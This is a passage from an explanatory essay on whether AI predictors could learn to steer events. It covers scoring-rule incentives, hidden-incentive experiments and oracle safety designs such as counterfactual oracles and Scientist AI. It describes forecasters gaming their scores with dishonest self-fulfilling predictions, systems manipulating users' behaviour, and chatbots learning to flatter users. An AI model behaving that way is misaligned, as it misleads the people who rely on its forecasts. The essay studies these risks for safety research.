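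The participants were acquaintances of the researchers, not a representative sample, and the Bing results come from only about 600 searches. But the European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, so the Google figures are probably not far off. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much traffic a rival site could lose. If 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, 70 per cent of those arrive while it ranks first or second, and changing the arrangement would take away about 53 per cent of these clicks, then Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic.

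That figure describes what Google could do, whereas the Commission's case was about Google actually demoting rival services while displaying its own in prominent boxes. Those actions are much better evidence of control than any number of successful predictions about where people will click.

### "It foresaw that too"

None of these tests can refute one form of the fear, because it fits anything that could happen. On this view, if people obey the machine, it foresaw that they would. If they resist, it foresaw that too, and their resistance is part of its plan. If the plan appears to fail, the machine intended it to fail.

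No observation supports the claim, made only afterwards, that the machine knew all along, because the same claim would have been made whatever had happened. Evidence favours a hypothesis when it made that evidence more likely than its rivals did. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can turn out in 1,048,576 ways, so a machine that names the right sequence in advance has done something a guesser would manage about once in a million attempts.

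The claim might still be true. A machine that wanted to hide its foresight would keep its forecasts private, so we wouldn't expect to find any. But what happens fits equally well with a hidden machine that wants people to resist and one that wants them to obey. The claim also doesn't give anyone a reason to give up. If the machine has foreseen whatever people do, whether they obey or resist, its foresight is no argument for either.

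Someone who defends the claim needs at least a dated forecast that an independent person held under seal before the event. It must describe the particular form the resistance took, since "some people will object" is true of almost anything. Because line 1 of the argument covers acts the machine never performs, the machine should also seal a forecast for each of several possible acts before a lottery decides which one it performs. The digital twins did poorly on a much easier test than this one.

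Even a perfect forecasting record would show only that the machine can predict what happens. Anyone who claims the machine controls what happens would also need evidence that the outcome would have been different if the machine had acted differently. They would have to name the machine's goal in advance, too, because any outcome can be called the goal afterward.

### Véliz on prediction and power

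Carissa Véliz's *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, argues that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." Martin Cohen's critical review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), quotes this as the one lesson she most wants readers to remember. Her argument doesn't require forecasters to be omniscient or even accurate. It also covers honest predictions, which she thinks can create political currents that change the world. She holds that an assertion about the future may be an estimate, a desire or a warning but never a fact, because what hasn't happened yet doesn't exist.

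Véliz compares today's algorithmic forecasts to ancient prophecies. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, she regards both as tools of authority that can obscure who is accountable. A bank clerk who refuses a loan, for instance, can blame the score. In a passage from her book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, she argues that if we were not trying to predict people's lives, we would be less interested in watching them and thereby controlling them.

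Cohen thinks her claim about facts goes too far, since it seems true already that two and two will make four tomorrow and that the sun will rise. He is also surprised that someone who attacks prediction is so fond of statistical predictions. She points out, for example, that if two randomly chosen Americans earn $10 million a year between them, one of them probably earns nearly all of it. These objections are reasonable, but the political part of her thesis doesn't depend on the claim about facts. A woman who is refused a loan because she is forecast to default goes without it whether or not there is already a fact about what she would have done.

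A more serious problem is that her thesis treats influence as in itself an exercise of power. An honest forecast can change the world without anyone intending it, as the newspaper's did. The people it harms may not care whether the harm was intended, and an institution that knows its forecasts do harm is responsible if it keeps issuing them. But intent affects what to do about the harm. Showing an honest forecaster what its forecasts are doing may be enough, whereas a regulator or a rival will probably have to stop one that profits from the harm.

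Véliz is right that predictions are often exercises of power, but it doesn't follow that people should have less to do with them. She advises readers to ignore the prophets and write the best life they can for themselves. Cohen objects that people who want to stop the bombing of civilians, or to protect nature from governments, have to care about the future and worldly power. A conservationist may forecast that a species will be extinct within ten years so that people will save it. That forecast is also an exercise of power, and it will be false if it persuades enough people to save the species.

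## Would a system trained only to predict learn to steer?

A system trained only to predict probably would not learn to steer if it learns only from records that its forecasts could not have changed. But if its score depends on events it can influence, the best-scoring forecast is usually a dishonest one that makes those events easier to predict. Some training methods produce such forecasts and others do not. Researchers have seen systems learn to steer in small simulations, but the language models that now learn forecasting from real events have had almost no opportunity to do so.

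### The oracle proposal

An oracle AI is a proposed system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in 2012 as a way to use a very capable machine safely. An oracle cannot move money or launch a missile, and people decide what to do with its answers. An oracle also looks like a counterexample to line 3 of the argument, because a system that aims only at accuracy seems to have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

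Abram Demski explored this question in a story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), about a machine that predicts whatever people ask it to. Its makers train it only to reduce its prediction errors, but it can also do that by making self-fulfilling predictions. If a customer often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do whatever it predicts, those forecasts come true more often than most. The machine then learns to repeat them, which makes the customer's habits even more regular, although nobody intended this.

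Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* shows how far such a loop can shift an outcome. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the donation. Whatever figure the charity names, the donor tears up the cheque and gives one pound less, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case. If a forecaster met the first donor repeatedly and always predicted the previous donation, the donations would fall by a pound each time until they reached £0, even though the forecaster never aimed to lower them.

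Armstrong concedes that real donors rarely behave like this. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If the owner of a profitable company asks an AI to predict next year's profit and the answer is zero, the owner may give up and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the answer is a hundred times last year's profit, the owner may stake everything on the one risky project that could earn so much. His most extreme example, a forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, shows that a single number can carry an instruction. The digits, read as positions in the alphabet, spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that sum. The example is far-fetched, and Armstrong thinks a simple predictor is unlikely to hit on such an answer suddenly.

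### Why honesty may not score best

Whether training favours such forecasts depends partly on how it scores them. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which honesty pays best, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic score. For a yes-or-no event it is

score = 1 − 2(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score rescaled so that higher is better. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5.

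If the true chance of the event is q, the average score works out as

average score = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The formula subtracts two penalties. The first is for inaccuracy, and it disappears when the forecast equals the true chance, q. The second is for the event's unpredictability. It is largest when q is 50 per cent and disappears when the event is certain to happen or not to happen. A weather forecaster can't change the second penalty, so the best policy is to remove the first by forecasting honestly. A forecaster who can influence q may be able to reduce the second penalty by more than dishonesty adds to the first.

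Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the response function is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are the fixed points, where one of the three brackets is zero: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the AI instead forecasts a certain run, the chance of one is

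R(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The forecast scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its average score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The same calculation for other forecasts gives this table.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.520 |
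| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecast that scores best also does the bank the most harm. Compared with an honest forecast of 90 per cent, it loses about 0.006 for inaccuracy but gains 0.078 because the run has become closer to certain. Honest forecasting wouldn't necessarily save the bank either, since an honest forecast of 10 per cent scores the same as an honest forecast of 90 per cent.

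The other common rule, the logarithmic score, helps only a little. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so anyone who was certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty. This rules out a forecast of 100 per cent here, but the best-scoring forecast is still about 97 per cent, which would make the chance of a run about 94 per cent. For yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence is limited, less common rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but no rule can do this for events with three or more possible outcomes. The less common rules are also impractical, because they make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others.

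No strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the honest forecast gets the top score when forecasts have no influence) removes the problem completely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for each rule there is some response function, with mild reactions and a single honest forecast, under which another forecast scores better. They also show that this is normal. If one draws smooth response functions at random, under fairly weak assumptions, the chance that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent is also honest is zero. For the quadratic score the reason is easy to see. At the best such forecast, a small change in p can't improve the average score, and setting the derivative to zero gives

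p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where R′(p) is how far the outcome moves for each unit the forecast moves. The left side is the forecast's error, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to be exactly 50 per cent. For the video platform's optimal forecast about cooking fans, R′(p) was a fifth and p was 33 points above 50, so the formula gives an exaggeration of nearly 7 points.

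By this formula, the best-scoring forecast is only slightly off when the forecaster has little influence. The error can't exceed half of R′(p), so if a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by a fiftieth of a point, the forecast is off by at most one percentage point. The errors become substantial as influence grows. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues of forecasts over several outcomes, with randomly chosen response functions, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

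An oracle with great influence would be more worrying, because the score rewards predictability of any kind. Hudson (2024) describes the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." That outcome would require both enormous influence and training that led the oracle to use it. The mathematics identifies which forecast scores best, but not whether a given training method will find it.

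### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests which training methods lead a system to learn to steer. The paper distinguishes between an incentive that is present, because steering would improve the system's score, and one that training reveals to the system, so that it learns to steer. An incentive can be present for years without affecting a system's behaviour, until an engineer changes the training method.

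In the first test, which is deliberately simple, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each, ignoring any effect on later numbers, is zero. But if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. The learner can thus reduce its later error by making a slightly larger one now. An ordinary learner, which adjusts its predictions a little after each error, passed the test by continuing to predict about zero.

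The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns. With large populations, the learners often failed the test. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 then makes smaller errors in the following steps, so the selection step copies it, even though no learner can connect its prediction with the later benefit.

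The second test shows that a system set to ignore future rewards may not do so. A learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a whole point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, even without any selection among learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A Q-learner usually repeats its last move, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and defection mostly follows defection. It therefore estimates about the same reward for both moves, although defecting gives a higher reward in any given round.

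The third experiment simulated a news site. A small neural network chose which type of article to put first and predicted what each visitor would click. By design, seeing a type of article made visitors more interested in it, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. Networks trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed visitors' interests more and the mix of visitors faster. Among networks with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those from population-based training had caused more change than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Below that level they had caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could improve their accuracy by changing the visitors.

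Krueger and colleagues built the influence into all three experiments, so the results don't measure how easily real readers change. But the scoring was the same with and without population-based training. A company could therefore check that its predictor's objective is harmless and still get a predictor that steers because of the training method.

### Which kinds of training reward steering?

The safest case is training on a fixed archive, which gives the system no incentive to steer people. In ordinary pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and the usual measure of its error is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. People wrote that text before the model made any predictions about it, so making people easier to predict can't reduce the model's error on it.

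Repeated retraining is less safe, because the new records include the effects of earlier forecasts. But each round still fits the model to records that it treats as given, so the model isn't rewarded for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process settles on honest forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson study the same idea in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, where training adjusts the forecast to fit the world but never the reverse. In the bank example, retraining settles on 90 or 10 per cent, depending on whether it starts above or below 60. It doesn't move to 100, which would score better, so the model isn't steering, although the bank's fate still depends on where training happened to start.

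*Predictors as Agents* describes a harder case, a powerful model that continually learns to predict what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. If the researchers consult the model about whom to hire or what to study, its predictions influence what the camera later records. The post argues that such a system can come to behave like an agent, even though its training rewards only prediction. If the training only corrects each error, I expect the kind of drift that ruined the donor's charity. Such drift can be harmful even though it isn't aimed at anything.

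Steering arises when someone selects among models by their results in the world. A firm that tries several versions of a model on live users and keeps the most accurate does by hand what population-based training does automatically. Hudson adds that economic competition could have the same effect if companies whose predictors steer outperform the others.

Reinforcement learning on live outcomes can reward steering directly. In this kind of training, a model tries various answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with the highest rewards. Suppose the newspaper's AI learns this way from its own published forecasts, with the quadratic score as its reward. Forecasts of 100 per cent will score 0.892 on average and forecasts of 90 per cent only 0.820, so with enough attempts the training will push the AI towards 100, even if it has no theory of bank runs.

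Whether training rewards steering also depends on how the method compares answers. GRPO, a popular method, has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average. If one answer is 100 per cent, the other three are 90, and the newspaper publishes only the first, the chance of a run rises to 94.6 per cent for all four forecasts. The three unpublished forecasts score 0.894 on average, slightly more than the published one, because they benefit from the extra predictability but exaggerate less. In this case, comparing answers within the group removes the reward for steering. Comparing results across different days instead would restore it.

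### Forecasters that learn from real events

Since 2025, researchers have trained many language models to forecast by rewarding them for accuracy about real events, most of which were already over. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and gave the models news articles from before each prediction date. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 and made a 10 per cent return in simulated betting. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved a model's Brier score by 27 per cent by rewarding it with proper scoring rules once the outcomes were known. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, gave a model more than 2,100 questions that the prediction market Polymarket had already settled, and let it search the web only for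 information from before each question's cutoff. Although these experiments use reinforcement learning, they don't reward steering, because a forecast about a settled question can't change the answer.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the risky case by using events that had not happened yet. Every evening the system collected 500 questions whose answers would be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. Three small open models searched the web and gave probabilities. The next evening the system looked up the answers, gave higher rewards to forecasts with lower squared error, and updated the models. After eight days, all three models were more accurate and better calibrated.

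The events in this experiment had not yet happened when the models forecast them, but the models still had almost no way to influence them. They could only search and give a number, which went into a training record and was not published. Han and colleagues also used GRPO, with four attempts at each question, all scored against the same outcome. So although the experiment shows that live outcomes can improve a forecaster, it did not test whether they can teach it to steer. Learning to steer would also be slow, because rewards from real events are sparse and delayed, as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

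These experiments show why extreme forecasts alone are poor evidence of steering, since a model that forecasts a bank run with certainty may just be badly trained. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, the training method may not preserve its incentive to be honest. GRPO usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group, which can make a model overconfident about events that are partly random.

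### Could a model learn to steer from an archive?

The reassuring argument about pretraining covers only what the training rewards, and a model may do something else once people start using it. Developers also usually train language models further, on human ratings or on tasks. Krueger and colleagues note that whenever training uses human feedback, a system could improve its score by changing what people prefer. This problem doesn't depend on forecasting, and chatbots that learn to please their users raise it in practice.

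A model trained only on an archive might still steer later. Hudson lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without being trained on the effects of its forecasts. One is that it might have learned to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. On an archive, such a model gives the same answers as one that reports what is likely, so the two score equally well in training. They differ only once forecasts affect events, when the model that reports what is likely would give the newspaper an honest forecast and the one that searches for the best score would give it 100 per cent.

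A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a simple predictor could not discover self-fulfilling forecasts, because its training data would not contain any. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually from the small effects that even ordinary forecasts have on people's behaviour. His reply works only if the model keeps learning after release. The objection also has a weakness, because past data includes many accounts of bank runs and rumours, as well as the story of Oedipus, and a capable model could work out from them that forecasts influence people.

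But a model can know that forecasts influence people without choosing its forecasts to influence them. To steer, it would have to estimate how people would respond to each forecast it might give, then pick the one that would score best. On an archive, that extra work never improves the score, so training doesn't favour it over simply reporting what is likely. It therefore seems possible but unlikely that a model would learn to steer from an archive alone, and more likely if later training teaches it to pursue goals.

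A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could describe the bank and its depositors to a forecasting model. In half the trials they would tell it that the newspaper will publish its forecast, and in the other half that the forecast will stay sealed. In the sealed trials they would fix the chance of a run at 90 per cent. An overconfident model should exaggerate about equally in both halves, while one that chooses forecasts for their effect should exaggerate more when told that its forecast will be published.

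## Can a predictor be built that gains nothing by steering?

In theory, researchers have found several ways to train or score a predictor so that it gains nothing by changing events, but their experiments so far are small simulations. Each design also has a drawback. Some answer a different question from the one people wanted to ask, and others work only if people use the forecasts in a particular way.

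### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

A forecast can't change events if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this fact to design what they call a counterfactual oracle. Suppose someone asks it what profit a company will make next year. The oracle writes down an answer, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually, say 99 times in 100, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. The other time, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic grader waits for the company's results and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. So

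average reward = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (average score when nobody reads the answer).

An answer that tricked its readers would affect only the first term, which is zero whatever they do. The second term has no readers to trick, so an honest answer scores best, as it does for a weather forecaster. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the profit it expects if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong (2019) concludes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a plain sequence predictor can do the same job without a reward.

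A forecast that is accurate when hidden can be wrong when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after the network publicly forecast 6. The only public forecast that would have come true for this company was 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but every profitable company with a public forecast made 30 per cent more than predicted.

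Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives as the main objection to the design that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. This objection is decisive for an investor but matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. They need to know what will happen if they do nothing, and a forecast for a world without the warning comes close to that.

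The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from questions whose answers are hidden. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes, and some of the hidden answers will be ones people badly needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that avoids this by hiding answers only in the system's internal model of the world, but then the answers are only as good as that model. The grader must also be able to check the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to give the treatment even when the answer stays hidden, or there will be no result to score.

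The design can fail when other oracles are in use. If the first oracle's answer is hidden and people ask a second oracle the same question, the first is forecasting a world that the second influences. The same happens if two companies each run a counterfactual oracle and hide their answers at different times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* lists such interactions among the factors that determine how safe these oracles are, and adds that the versions engineers know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

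### Forecasting each choice separately

No single forecast was right for the health ministry that orders vaccines whenever the predicted chance of an epidemic reaches 50 per cent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) solves a similar problem about social distancing by asking for two forecasts, one without distancing and one with it. If an epidemic is certain without distancing and impossible with it, the correct forecasts are 100 per cent and 0 per cent. They remain correct when policymakers see them and impose distancing, and no epidemic follows.

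This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the policymakers' decision, so it has no influence once that decision is fixed. If frightened people read the first half of the pair and stay at home whatever the government does, the forecast also affects the epidemic through their behaviour, and the problem returns. Boeken and colleagues prove that ruling out every influence except through the decision is necessary as well as sufficient, if all one knows is which things can influence which.

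The actions must also be specific. In an example from Hudson, a professor asks a predictor how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, without saying what they would order. A low forecast might lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant would fix this. The list could be long, but Hudson shows that repeatedly splitting the options in half and asking which half is better takes only about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

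A harder problem is that people can check only the forecast for the action they take. Suppose a patient must choose between two operations, one of which succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses the better operation, and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better operation a 20 per cent chance and the worse one its true 25 per cent, the patient chooses the worse one, and the false forecast is never checked. The forecaster's average squared error falls to 0.1875, because an operation that usually fails is easier to predict than one that succeeds half the time.

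The numbers come from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule which treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when people always choose the option that looks best. One solution is to choose at random occasionally, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but few patients would accept the worse operation for that reason. Another is to reward the forecaster for successful operations. Boeken and colleagues show that this can work, and that a small bonus for accuracy can also keep the forecast for the chosen operation honest. But rewarding success gives the predictor a stake in what happens, which an oracle was supposed to avoid. It also requires someone to define exactly what a good outcome is.

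### Setting forecasters against one another

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each by how much it beats the others. With two forecasters,

score = rival's squared error − own squared error.

If one predictor steers the patient towards the more predictable operation, both predictors' errors fall by the same amount. The difference between the errors doesn't change, so the predictor gains nothing by steering.

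The forecasters don't gain by lying about the better operation either. Suppose both give it 20 per cent, and the patient believes the more favourable forecast for each operation. The patient chooses the worse operation, and both forecasters score zero. If one raises its forecast to the true figure of 50 per cent, the patient switches to the better operation, and the honest forecaster beats its rival by an average of 0.3² = 0.09. The pair of lies is therefore unstable, whereas neither forecaster can gain by departing from a pair of honest forecasts.

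Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum competition can achieve this. If so, a developer is unlikely to choose the right incentives by accident.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models with a reward for influencing the simulated user's choice of action. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving, whereas with competition both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also trained manipulation out of models that had already learned it, and did so faster than removing the reward for influence when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model.

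The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. If one forecaster has more information than its rival about one of the operations, its expected margin of victory is larger when the patient chooses that operation, which gives it an incentive to steer the patient toward it. Using copies of the same model reduces this problem, and Hudson's slightly different versions still gave honest forecasts. It is still unknown how two very capable systems with different information would behave.

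### Changing what the score rewards

One could also keep a single public forecast and change the scoring rule. To make yes-or-no forecasts nearly honest, Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the forecast p, in proportion to e^(Kp). The best-scoring forecast then misses the true chance by R′(p)/K, where R′(p) is again the strength of the forecast's influence, so a large K makes the miss small.

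It also makes the rule nearly useless for training. Suppose each extra point in the forecast moves the chance of the event by half a point, and the designer will accept a miss of one point. Then K must be 50, and a small error near 70 per cent is penalised e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as heavily as the same error near 50, so training would hardly correct errors near 50. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps forecasts this honest has a similar defect. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the error shrink faster than the forecaster's influence does.

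These rules also favour some honest forecasts over others. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true, a rule whose penalties grow towards 100 favours a forecast near 90, while its mirror image favours one near 10. A designer who wants to prevent a bank run could choose the mirror image, but would then be deciding what happens to the bank.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) suggests paying the forecaster a flat fee and penalizing it if an audit exposes a false forecast. Because the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, the forecaster can increase its income only by avoiding the penalty. This is roughly how people treat a salaried expert. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. An auditor would also need an independent estimate of the true probability.

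Boeken and colleagues offer something close to a statistical audit. The usual quadratic score penalises unpredictability as well as inaccuracy, which is why steering pays. They propose to estimate the inaccuracy and score only that. If a forecaster gives the same probability p to n similar cases, and the event happens in a share s of them, then

estimated inaccuracy = (s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

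Because s differs from the true chance by luck, the first term is too large, on average by exactly the amount the second term removes. Making the event more predictable therefore no longer improves the score, and every forecast that comes true scores equally well. The method needs at least two cases for each action people take, and preferably many more, so a hospital with thousands of similar patients could use it but a newspaper writing about one bank could not.

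### Training for stability

Training can aim for performative stability instead of the lowest error, so that the predictor isn't rewarded for changing events. Repeated retraining is one way to do this, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market can also work. When the market has many small traders, none of them can move the price enough to profit from its effect on events, so the price ends up close to a forecast that comes true.

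The main drawback is that the result can depend on where training started, as it did for the bank. Conditional forecasts can remove this dependence. Boeken and colleagues show that if such a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, a model retrained on the results is immediately both stable and optimal. But the data still cover only the actions people took, and choosing among the finished models by their accuracy on live users would again favor models that influence those users.

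### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a powerful AI, which they call Scientist AI, that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. Their original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggests limiting the AI's influence with a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or by asking it only counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training idea and handles influence differently.

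Developers train the central part, the Predictor, on a fixed body of data. They must not reward a version of it for what happens after people use its forecasts, or choose between versions on that basis. Later events may enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations. Most texts enter the data as "this person claimed X" rather than "X". The aim is for the Predictor to learn why people pursue goals and tell lies, without learning to do the same.

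The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. An engineer can ask it for the chance of a bank run if the newspaper publishes 10 per cent, or 60, or 90. A separate program, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast q that would remain correct after publication:

q = the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes q.

When several forecasts pass, the scaffold chooses by written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish 10 per cent. If none passes, it can publish the forecast with the smallest discrepancy. If publishing anything looks too dangerous, a guardrail withholds the answer.

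This is much better than an oracle that silently picks whichever forecast scores best. But the scaffold selects a forecast for its effect on the bank, so the system as a whole exercises some control even if the Predictor doesn't. The Predictor must also predict how people would respond to forecasts that haven't been published, and current AI systems are worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

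Heitzig would prefer to leave the scaffold no choice. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would all come true. He proposes that the oracle report a range, fixed by a mathematical rule, that stays correct whichever part of it she decides to believe. Under some simplifying conditions, one end of the range is the chance of success if the oracle says nothing, and the other is the forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. If the startup has a 40 per cent chance when the oracle says nothing, the answer is "10 to 40 per cent". A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling answers equally gives "10 to 90 per cent", which is too wide to be much use to her. Somebody still has to choose between the two rules, but they can do so before anyone asks about a particular startup.

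Bengio and colleagues support their design with a theorem:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the data without supplying a finished method, and the theorem doesn't cover people who misuse honest forecasts or several Predictors that influence one another. *AI Safety* (2026) sensibly recommends backing up the Predictor with other, partly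 independent controls.

### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | Assumption about training | Assumption about use |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Only unread answers earn a reward, and nobody can tamper with the grader | People accept some hidden answers and don't ask another oracle |
| Conditional forecasts | The predictor learns what each action would cause | The forecast affects events only through the chosen action |
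| Competing forecasters | All the forecasters have the same information | One honest forecaster can change the decision |
| Scoring inaccuracy alone | Each forecast covers several similar cases | People respond to the forecast in the same way in each case |
| Performative stability | Forecasts earn no credit for changing events | Nobody picks models by their accuracy on live users |
| Scientist AI | The data are fixed, and consequences never influence training | The scaffold follows written rules, and people check them |

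Developers can meet most of the assumptions about training if they want to. The assumptions about use are less likely to hold, because breaking them can be profitable. Companies routinely compare models on live users, and a company that does this may never notice that the model it chooses makes its customers more predictable.

The proposals also suit different problems. A hospital could train a model on old records, use it to predict how each patient would do under each treatment, and measure its error over thousands of patients. The newspaper is forecasting for only one bank, and its many readers each make a separate decision. If it publishes a single forecast that will come true, it also determines whether a run is likely, and a good design can at most ensure that the choice is made openly.

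## When does anticipating a person become manipulating them?

Ruth sleeps badly and is considering a pill that gives one user in ten a headache the next morning. Her doctor knows that she will take it if he says nine users in ten have no side effects, and refuse it if he says one in ten has them. He thinks the pill would help her, so he uses the first wording. An online pharmacy has learned the same thing about Ruth from her past purchases, and it shows her the first wording because that sells more pills. A chatbot also gives her the first wording, because its training rewarded answers that users liked, and people like Ruth tend to prefer reassuring ones.

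All three make the same correct forecast and tell Ruth the same true thing. If the pharmacy is manipulating her and the doctor is not, the reason can't be that the pharmacy predicts her better. Most people would probably think worse of the pharmacy, but it is hard to say why, and even harder to judge the chatbot.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of their accounts into three groups. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, some that it is a kind of trickery, and some that it is a kind of pressure.

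Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked as people imagine, which it probably doesn't. Ruth does think about the pill before deciding, so nobody bypasses her reason in this strict sense. A looser version of the account counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This would include the doctor's wording, because "nine in ten are fine" and "one in ten are not" contain the same information and shouldn't lead to different decisions. But it would also include wearing a suit to a job interview, or showing drivers a gruesome film about texting at the wheel that tells them nothing new. Few people would call either manipulation.

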